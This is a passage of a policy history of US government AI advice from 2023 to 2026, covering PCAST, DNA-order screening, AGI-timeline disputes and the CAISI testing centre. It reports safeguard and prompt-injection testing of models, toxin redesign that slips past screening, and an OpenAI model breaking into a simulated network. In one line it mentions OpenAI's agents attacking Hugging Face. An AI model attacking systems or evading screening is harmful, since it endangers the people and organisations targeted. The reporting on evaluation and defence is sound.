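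Other members were more cautious. Saul Perlmutter, a physicist, worried that AI could make people "armed but dangerous" by letting them produce something that looks like real analysis but answers the wrong question. Tao had opened with AI's prediction of millions of new stable materials. But Greene, his co-leader, said nobody in her field, which studies materials such as superconductors, believed that DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new ones. Tao agreed that laboratory experiments had to settle the matter.

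William Press, a computer scientist and biologist, thought models could help check their own work. He had asked one to write code for analysing census data, then asked how to find out whether the code would introduce bias. The model wrote a second program to test for it. Press added that models have no pride of ownership to interfere with such checks. However, a model that misunderstands a problem may well repeat its mistake in the test.

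The members approved the report unanimously. The minutes do not record anyone mentioning general AI, loss of control or the company leaders' warning from the previous year.

### Why PCAST wrote about science

The simplest explanation is that Biden had asked PCAST to. He had assigned AI's effects on national security, jobs, education and criminal justice to other parts of government, and the slides for PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) described these broader effects as "beyond the scope of this report". Work on the authenticity of pictures and video also went elsewhere, although it had been the working group's first subject. The group had consulted 21 people, including Hany Farid, an expert on faked images, and specialists from the BBC, Adobe and Microsoft. PCAST does not appear to have published a separate report on disinformation.

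But the president's request can explain only part of the omission. The group had chosen its five questions in May 2023, more than five months before the order, and PCAST can take up subjects on its own initiative. It could have written a second report, or a short letter, on what the government should do if general AI arrived early.

The members' backgrounds probably mattered too. Many were scientists who could judge from their own work what AI did for chemistry or physics, but they had little to test when it came to general AI. They also expected AI to remain an assistant to scientists, so the prospect of it replacing them seemed less urgent. They may also have assumed that others in the White House were dealing with general AI. The group consulted Ben Buchanan of the National Security Council, who expected general AI much sooner than PCAST's wording implied. If each body left the subject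 to another, Biden could have received a lot of advice on AI but no public assessment of when general AI might arrive.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

During PCAST's debate, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said OSTP and other agencies would soon advise on new tools for screening DNA orders. A biologist can email a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it back. Someone who designs a dangerous virus on a computer, with or without AI, still has to obtain the physical material, so screening could still stop an attack if controls on AI models fail.

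Biden's executive order had given OSTP 180 days to design a framework for screening orders for synthetic genetic material, and OSTP published it on 29 April 2024, the same day as PCAST (2024). Under the framework, a company compares each customer's order with known sequences of concern, such as genes that make a virus more dangerous, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy them. It also keeps records and reports suspicious orders. Companies would at first check stretches of 200 genetic letters, then stretches of 50 from October 2026, because a buyer could otherwise order a dangerous gene in short pieces and join them together.

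OSTP had no power to impose this on every company, so scientists with federal research money would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, starting in late April 2025. Most suppliers want these customers, so the rule gave them a commercial reason to take part. But a private buyer could still look for a company that did not screen.

AI could also make screening less reliable. Older screening software looks for similarity to known threats, and a protein-design model can rewrite a toxin so that it looks different but may still work. Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that some screening programs missed many of these redesigned sequences. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to work. The companies would have to keep updating the software as design models improved.

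### After the revocation

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. This ended the duty to report models above the two thresholds. Three days later, Trump told his science adviser, who also directs OSTP, to work with the national security adviser and the special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency to review everything agencies had done under the order.

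The DNA screening framework lasted longer because OSTP had already issued it as a separate document. In May 2025, just after the rule for federally funded scientists was due to take effect, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He also asked for a plan to cover buyers without federal funding, which would close the largest gap in Biden's version. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for enforcement instead of voluntary assurances from suppliers. OSTP had not issued a new framework when the 90 days ended in early August.

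## The dispute over whether general AI is near, 2024 to mid-2026

In April 2024, PCAST told Joe Biden that AI that could completely replace people at real work was still in the "far future". Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, expected AI powerful enough to transform society by about 2030. Donald Trump's best-known AI adviser, David Sacks, called general AI "overhyped" in August 2025, but within a year OSTP was planning for AI agents that would do much of the work of science. The main White House documents don't appear to give a date for general AI, so the kind of AI officials planned for is the best guide to what they expected.

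### Buchanan's forecast

Buchanan gave his forecast in an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in March 2025, about six weeks after he left the White House. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, he thought "transformative AI" would probably arrive before the end of the decade and was urging policymakers and journalists to take this possibility more seriously. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI could still fail at some things that any adult can do, so it isn't quite the same as general AI.

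Even so, Buchanan's estimate differed greatly from that of the advisers in 2016, who thought general AI very unlikely before October 2036. He was speaking as a former official, and Biden's White House does not appear to have adopted his date.

Klein titled the episode "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", an exaggeration, since PCAST had told the president nearly the opposite a year earlier. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about AI, objected that Klein was too certain that general AI was almost here, though he agreed in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that it would matter a great deal when it came.

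### The argument from computing power

Buchanan explained his reasons in a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He became convinced between 2018 and 2020, as researchers worked out scaling laws. These measured relationships let developers roughly predict how much a model's performance will improve if they make it larger and train it with more data and computing power.

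In a 2020 paper, Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues quantified this relationship. That May, OpenAI released GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, and Buchanan took it as further evidence that large investments in AI would pay off. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* that summer that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power.

Buchanan's argument is strong on the direction of progress but weaker on when transformative AI will arrive. More computing makes models better, companies kept buying more of it, and the relationship held for the next five years. But the 2020 paper measured how well a model predicts text, and nobody has a formula that converts that score into the ability to run an office or a laboratory. Buchanan said that his views in 2021 were reasonable inferences that he couldn't prove. By late 2025, events had supported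 his view that computing power was important, but the arrival date of transformative AI was still uncertain.

### What Biden's staff did

Buchanan joined the White House in 2021 with a few colleagues who shared his views on computing power. They persuaded Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, to support limits on selling advanced chips to China. The government introduced the limits in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Officials justified them by citing uses such as nuclear weapons research and codebreaking. Buchanan thought the policy made sense even for someone who didn't believe in general AI.

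The 2016 advisers had also claimed that their policies would be right whether or not general AI was near. That claim is more convincing for limits on chips, because the same chip can run a weapons simulation today and train a more capable model later. But how strict the limits should be still depends on the forecast. Buchanan wanted stricter limits sooner, including on a type of fast memory that AI chips need, and he admitted that officials had chosen the wrong technical measure in 2022. During one discussion, a colleague told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory while the rest of them were dealing with practice.

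The White House released its *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 24 October 2024, less than two weeks before the presidential election. Biden had ordered it in his executive order on AI a year earlier, and it runs to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The memorandum calls AI an "era-defining technology", according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Releases Memorandum on Advancing U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Biden wanted agencies to adopt AI with "responsible speed" while respecting civil rights and privacy. He warned that acting too slowly risked "losing ground to strategic competitors".

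Buchanan, who worked on the memorandum, drew attention to a line in its introduction about a change within AI. He wanted Pentagon officials to bring each new general-purpose model from a company such as Google into classified work soon after its release, and to reorganize the work around it, as factory owners once did for electricity. This differs from funding AI research, which the officials might say they had done since the 1980s. His approach assumes that general-purpose models will keep improving quickly, but it does not require them to match people at everything.

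### Sacks's case against a rapid takeoff

Sacks, a technology investor, was Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he wrote on X on 9 August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He was disputing the idea of a rapid takeoff, in which one company's model starts to improve itself, surpasses every rival and soon becomes far more capable than people.

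The full post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), gives three main reasons. The leading models scored similarly on standard tests. Companies kept overtaking one another, which should be impossible once one of them has taken off. The models were also developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics. Sacks was pleased that five American companies were competing at the frontier. His worst fear was that one dominant company would work with the government to censor and control people, and competition made that harder. He gave no date for general AI and added that the situation "could change".

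These observations show that no company had achieved a takeoff by August 2025, but they are much weaker evidence about the following years. People who expect a takeoff generally think it will begin when AI can do most AI research, and they would also expect a close race until then. If five companies improved at the same pace and all reached general AI in 2029, everything Sacks observed in 2025 would still have been true, and so would Buchanan's forecast.

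Sacks also argued that people would still be needed at work. Models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, he wrote, and they needed a lot of prompting and checking before they produced anything of value to a business. He concluded that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". The point about objectives is weak, because most employees don't set their company's objectives either. If one manager with good software can do the work of five clerks, most of the clerks may still lose their jobs. The need for prompting and checking was a better reason to doubt the predictions, but developers were working to remove it.

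### The AI Action Plan

Two weeks before the post, Sacks, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had signed the White House's AI Action Plan. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Much of it is about removing regulations, building data centers and selling American technology abroad.

But officials also prepared for dangerous models. They asked the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including whether the models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They wanted to enforce screening of synthetic DNA orders and have suppliers share information, so that a suspicious buyer refused by one company could not order from another.

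Another provision calls for DARPA to lead research into how to control models, protect them from deliberate attack and understand why they produce a particular answer, which researchers call interpretability. The officials reasoned that developers often can't explain what a model does, which makes it hard to rely on AI in war or wherever else lives are at stake. Their motive differs from the fear of an AI takeover but supports much of the same research. Someone who expected general AI by 2030 would probably have asked for all of these measures, with more money and earlier deadlines.

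The plan therefore assumes that models will become capable enough to help someone build a weapon and useful enough for the military to depend on. The government started testing them without first having to decide whether they would also become general AI.

### Kratsios on regulation and China

Kratsios defended the plan before a House subcommittee on 14 January 2026. He said that a "tremendous patchwork of laws" in different states would favor "deep-pocketed" technology companies, which can afford to comply (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). Trump had recently signed an order that sought to block such laws. Kratsios also said the administration would "continue to push back against global AI governance" at the United Nations and elsewhere, and defend American companies from foreign rules.

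His point about cost is reasonable, but a single federal law would solve that problem just as well as no law. His argument also doesn't depend on when general AI arrives, because different state rules would cost a small company about the same whether it were three years away or thirty.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the hearing, was glad the plan gave the testing centre the "critical work" of evaluating frontier models. He said a coming bill would establish the centre in law. Haley Stevens, the senior Democrat, objected that the 2026 budget cut $325 million and 500 jobs from NIST, the agency responsible for the centre. Officials who expected dangerous models soon would have had good reason to protect NIST's funding.

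In July, Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for scientific research with AI, should improve AI as well as science. In his prepared testimony, he said the mission's hardest problems would "inspire and test new AI methods and architectures". The government was thus hoping to speed up AI development, in addition to removing rules that slowed companies down.

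### An economic forecast without general AI

The president's Council of Economic Advisers, which is separate from the science advisers, published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* in January 2026. The council called general AI an important topic but "generally outside the scope" of its analysis. It described all existing AI, including ChatGPT and AI agents, as "specialized" because none of it could do everything a person can.

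The council excluded general AI from its analysis, though it noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aimed to build it or something beyond it. This left out by far the largest possible effect. The council collected estimates of how much AI would raise economic output, most of them over about ten years, and they ranged from around 1% to 45%. All of these assume that AI can replace only some human work. For AI that could do every human task, the council cited a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the economy grows by 45% every year. At that rate it would be about 41 times as large after ten years.

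The two-way classification also poorly describes AI that might fall between specialized and general. An AI that did 95% of office tasks would still count as specialized under the council's definition, but it would probably affect jobs far more than the chatbots of 2025 did. The council expected AI to create work in the long run, as steam power and computers had, but it allowed in one sentence that AI could be an exception if it learned to work as independently as people do.

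The council thought general AI was still some way off. It wrote that the best AI agents could not carry out substantial projects alone, or even replace a remote executive assistant. It also warned that future AI would "likely be very different from the AI of today".

### A plan for science with AI agents

By July 2026, OSTP was describing much more independent systems in the White House report *Science: A New Golden Age*, Kratsios's attempt to update the 1945 report on which the United States built its postwar system of research funding. OSTP wrote that AI agents could now write whole software applications, analyze experimental data and run laboratory equipment "without human intervention". It expected AI to later choose promising questions, design experiments and help turn discoveries into products.

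In OSTP's example of how this might work, a funder offers a million dollars for a way to treat a rare disease. One AI agent spots a lead and pays other agents to check it. Those agents hire an automated laboratory over the internet to run the experiment. People decide which problems deserve a large reward and step in when the results are ambiguous. OSTP accepted that no such system existed in mature form, but thought "trillions of AI agents" might one day do research while people set the direction.

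Agents that could do all this would match a good research team at many tasks, which is close to general AI in one important field. Yet the Genesis Mission's official goal was modest: to double the productivity of American science within a decade, or about 7% growth a year. OSTP's chapter on AI gave no date for general AI.

OSTP explained the gap by saying that thinking is only part of research. Cells take time to divide, factories take time to build, and regulators and journals are slow. Suppose a project needs five years of thinking and five years of laboratory work. An AI that did all the thinking in an afternoon would only double the project's speed. OSTP hoped that automated laboratories would shorten the laboratory work too, and suggested that new materials, which can take 20 years to bring into use, might then take about two.

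OSTP mostly described risks to science. AI can produce plausible papers faster than anyone can check them, and submissions to one leading AI conference had already risen 60% in a single year. OSTP therefore wanted AI systems that would rerun each study's analysis and compare the results. It accepted that people might have to trust knowledge that "no single person fully grasps". But it did not discuss what to do if AI agents pursued something other than what people had asked for, a problem that the NSTC had included in its 2016 and 2023 research plans.

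Kratsios and Russell Vought, the budget director, attached to the report their memo instructing agencies on research priorities for the 2028 budget, and agencies had 90 days to submit plans for carrying it out, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026).

### How fast AI is improving

The two sides disagreed less about the measurements than about what would follow from them. Trump's Council of Economic Advisers published some of the best evidence for Buchanan's forecast. The table shows three of the trends it reported and where each would lead if it continued for five years, to about the end of 2030.

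| Trend | Rate | Increase over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | 4 times a year | About 1,000 times |
| Cost of training a model, in hardware and energy | 2.4 times a year | About 80 times |
| Length of software task that AI completes half the time | Doubles every 7 months | About 380 times |

The third trend, measured by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, is growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. If a model can complete a five-hour task at the end of 2025 and the trend continues, models could complete tasks of about 1,900 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, by the end of 2030. An AI that could do a year's work on its own would weaken Sacks's argument that models need constant prompting.

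There are good reasons for caution. METR's tasks are in software, where a computer can often check the answer, and its measure requires a model to succeed only half the time, which is too unreliable for most jobs. Rising costs could also end the growth in computing power. Training xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million in 2025, and eighty times that is $39 billion for one model. Companies that committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure that year could spend that much, but only if investors keep expecting a return.

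Officials' descriptions of AI agents also changed quickly. In August 2025, Sacks emphasized the need for prompting and checking. Five months later, the economists thought an agent could not replace a remote assistant, and by July 2026 OSTP described agents running laboratory equipment by themselves. These descriptions come from different people with different purposes, and OSTP had a program to promote, but they changed in the direction Buchanan expected.

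### Whether slowing down would help

Neither administration proposed that American companies pause. Buchanan wanted the United States to stay as far ahead of China as it could, and he wanted to slow China's AI development more than anyone else's. He said the lead "buys us time" to prepare, and that a government that wasted the time would get "zero points". He considered hiring part of that preparation, and estimated that Biden's White House had helped agencies hire more than a thousand people to work on AI in 2023 and 2024.

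Trump's advisers put more weight on the harm from delay. OSTP complained that regulators were good at seeing the risks of action but "blind to the costs of inaction". In January, Fortune (2026) reported Sacks's warning that pessimism about AI could make America lose the AI race. By August he was accusing Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that many Americans associate with long lines. Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation (*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, 2026).

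How much a safety rule would reduce the US lead in AI depends on how long it delays developers. The Council of Economic Advisers cited a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that the best models from seven countries, including China, were all within 11 months of the frontier. A two-week test before release would use up a small part of an 11-month lead. A six-month licensing process would use up more than half of it, if American developers had to stop work while they waited and Chinese developers did not. Sacks's objection is a serious one to slow licensing, but it doesn't apply to the quick tests that his own Action Plan supported.

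A year's delay helps only if someone uses it to finish a safety test, train inspectors or repair vulnerable software. Understanding AI pointed out that many people want policymakers to take general AI seriously, but it is unclear what that means in practice.

### The cost of coming second

Both administrations thought that losing to China in AI would be very damaging, for somewhat different reasons. The economists named their paper after the Great Divergence, the period when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and asked whether AI would cause a second one. They cited Stanford University's AI Index, which put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. They also cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity. That estimate is uncertain because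 its sample covers only 10–20% of the world total.

Other figures in their paper suggest that a country can benefit from AI without building the best models. Americans accounted for only 19% of visits to ChatGPT, and people in Israel and Singapore used Anthropic's Claude more per person than anyone else. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1%, partly because they lacked electricity. On this evidence, the countries most likely to fall behind economically are those that can't use AI at all.

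Buchanan was more worried about war. Britain and France developed the tank during the First World War, but Germany used it better at the start of the Second. He feared that American companies would likewise invent the most powerful AI but another country's army would be the first to use it well, leaving the United States behind militarily even if it built general AI first.

Sacks's two main positions are hard to reconcile. If rival models stay close in capability, as he expected, a country a few months behind can soon build or buy something comparable. Coming second is most dangerous if the leader's AI begins to improve itself, the scenario he rejected. He could still worry that China would win customers worldwide with cheap open models, but that loss would build up over years and leave American companies time to respond.

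## The government centre that tests AI models

When Ben Buchanan and David Sacks argued about general AI, no official measurement could settle the matter. A small centre in the Commerce Department is the only civilian federal office whose main work is measuring what AI models can do. The centre can show the president's advisers how well a model writes software or how often it refuses dangerous requests, so they don't have to rely only on experts' opinions. By November 2026, the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its results.

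### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and made it part of NIST. The institute outlasted Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

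The department told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also wanted the centre to compare American and foreign models, look for backdoors in the foreign ones, and oppose burdensome regulation abroad. None of these duties requires a forecast, and no one has asked the centre to estimate when general AI will arrive.

In late September 2026, Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The order gave the centre its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties in almost the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place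 of "AI".

Congress has never written the centre into law, so a commerce secretary can change its name and mission without Congress's approval. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to make the centre permanent, said it was "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The House science committee approved his bill in June 2026, but it does not appear to have become law.

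The centre has no power to make a company submit a model either. It depends on voluntary agreements, and its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic go back to Biden's presidency. In May 2026 it announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. White House officials told it to take the announcement down, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times. Like the 2016 request that companies report milestones, voluntary agreements let a company hold back its most worrying model.

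### How the centre tests a model

The centre's testers reach American models through cloud services, and some companies give them versions that the public can't use. For example, the centre measured the abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that can't do it. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The centre runs these on its own servers without needing permission.

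Next, the testers repeat a few of the developer's own tests. If they get the same results, a low score on other tests is probably not due to a mistake in their setup. They then give every model the same kinds of tasks, with the same limits on how much text it can process. The shared limits make the comparison fair, but a model might do better with a higher limit.

The centre combines the results into one score using item response theory, a method that examiners developed for students. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

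p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. The testers find the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, and rescale them so that an extra 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving any task by ten.

In May 2026, CAISI gave 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and 1,260 to GPT-5.5. That gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance, and if DeepSeek's has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have about a 61% chance.

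The same evaluation is a good argument for having a government tester. DeepSeek's own figures put its model level with American models that were about two months old. The centre found it closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek had picked the tests it reported, while the centre had committed to a list in advance, including two sets of questions that the public had not seen. An adviser who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have thought China was about six months closer to the frontier than the centre found, which is a large difference in the debate over how much delay American developers can accept.

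### One evaluation in detail

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the centre finished testing it about three weeks later. The table gives some of the scores, as percentages, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Advanced high school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
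| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another computer language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Cybersecurity puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Exploiting known flaws in browser software | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

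GLM-5.2 was about as good as the American models on mathematics and science questions, but it was 36 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, far more than the margin of error. PortBench is the centre's own test and its questions are secret, so a developer can't train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. The centre agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

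Overall, the centre judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. This comparison is useful to a president because American companies can put filters around their own models, but not around a Chinese model that people run at home. One model is weak evidence of a typical gap, but if the four-month gap is typical, officials have about that long after an American model's release to prepare for a comparable one that anyone can download.

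The centre also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused during ten longer exercises that involved developing an attack. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The findings on refusals matter less than the capability scores, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards.

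### Using the scores to forecast

The centre plots its combined scores over time and fits a straight line to the best models from each country. Extending a measured trend was the best way to predict dates in Fye and colleagues' data, so advisers have a better basis for forecasting than the 2016 council had. They still couldn't use the chart to predict when general AI will arrive, because no one knows what score it would get. A test also stops being informative once models master it, and all four models in the table already scored at least 97% in mathematics.

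The single score is also based on the assumption that a model has one general level of ability, but GLM-5.2's results were very uneven. A model could raise its average by improving at science questions and still be unable to run a project. Real work is also harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an AI agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistake it made along the way. There is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave outside the laboratory.

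### The halt to publication

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and some officials attributed his removal to the administration's quarrel with that company. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since.

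On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

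CAISI (2026) released at least one assessment during the halt, that of GLM-5.2, on 17 July. Officials may have allowed it because the model was Chinese and people could already download it, but none appears to have said so. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the only one in the news section of the centre's web page.

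Officials finalized the new testing system in August without making it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for the documents, reached an agreement with the government in September. Around the start of November, the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

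There are reasons for some secrecy. Full details of how a model broke into a network could help a criminal do the same, and a company may not show officials an unreleased product if it expects the details to become public soon afterwards. These are reasons to withhold methods and trade secrets, but publishing how often a model succeeded, and under what conditions, would give an attacker little help. PCAST especially needs findings that it can cite in its public reports.

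### Ten million dollars a year

The centre received $10 million in each of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 budget years. Each year's funding is about 2% of what xAI spent on training one model, Grok 4. In July, OSTP director Michael Kratsios told Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said testing experts could easily earn more at a company, and he hoped to recruit them for limited tours of duty.

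Kratsios's support for testing was a change of emphasis, since six months earlier he had wanted the centre to concentrate on technical standards. He voiced that support in the week OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Obernolte's bill would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed the higher figure in committee but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the work would cost.

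In mid-2026 the administration made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The centre apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the decision, and Fall was briefed on the model's abilities. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that these tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among people close to the president. In August, five Democratic senators warned that unexplained decisions like these could push customers toward Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

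### Moving closer to the White House

On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who did not want to be named. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had carried a more specific account from The Information. According to that account, three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited in April to help manage the centre.

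A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre and instead mentioned Trump's new Super Intelligence Force.

Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings inconvenient for the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Companies hire private evaluators, but they can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them. If the government centre couldn't report its findings freely, the public would have few independent checks.

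Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of the summer lend this view some support, since an independent office offers little protection if nobody has to read its results. Kratsios, who would supervise the officials, has also told Congress that the centre needs more resources.

Both arguments could be right, since the centre might gain influence inside government while outsiders lose the means to check its work. Reporting to the White House need not distort the centre's results, but combining it with secrecy is more worrying, because outsiders could not tell if officials softened a finding before it reached the president. Publishing the tests and scores would address most of this concern without moving staff back to the Commerce Department.

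### What Britain's institute published

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government also founded in 2023, does similar work with far more money. The Associated Press put the American centre's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. These ratios imply a British budget of roughly $60 million to $80 million. OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, and none from the American centre, in their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable.

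The institute has no direct regulatory powers and is close to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute still publishes findings about American models, including findings that are awkward for the developers.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) described how two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. Staff had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

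Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a model's ability, but they don't show that it always succeeds. If the runs were independent, a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The conditions also favored the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and nobody was defending the network. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the researchers had intended, though no passwords. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections.

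Outsiders can debate these conditions only because the institute disclosed them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did so immediately, warning that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

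Haigh's agency told organizations to deal with software vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to assume that any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was out of date. The institute had shared the findings with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before his 30 November call for humans to keep control of AI, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. The prime minister, the security agency and hospital computer staff could therefore all use the same measurement within a few days.

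American advisers can also read the British report, which serves them nearly as well when it covers their question. But British officials choose what to test, and they have no reason to measure, for example, how a model would perform against a particular American power company's defenses. The president would need the American centre for that kind of test, and Congress and the public would need the centre to start publishing again to see the results.

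## The 2026 AI task force and the risk report it asked PCAST to write

In October 2026 Donald Trump gave a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, the job of advising him on how to respond to the testing centre's measurements of what AI models can do. The task force asked PCAST to evaluate three kinds of AI risk. PCAST had not published its report by 5 December, and the administration had called off a meeting on the subject. Most of PCAST's members run, used to run or invest in technology companies. Two of them signed the voluntary safety pledge that the task force is putting into practice.

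### Fourteen months without members

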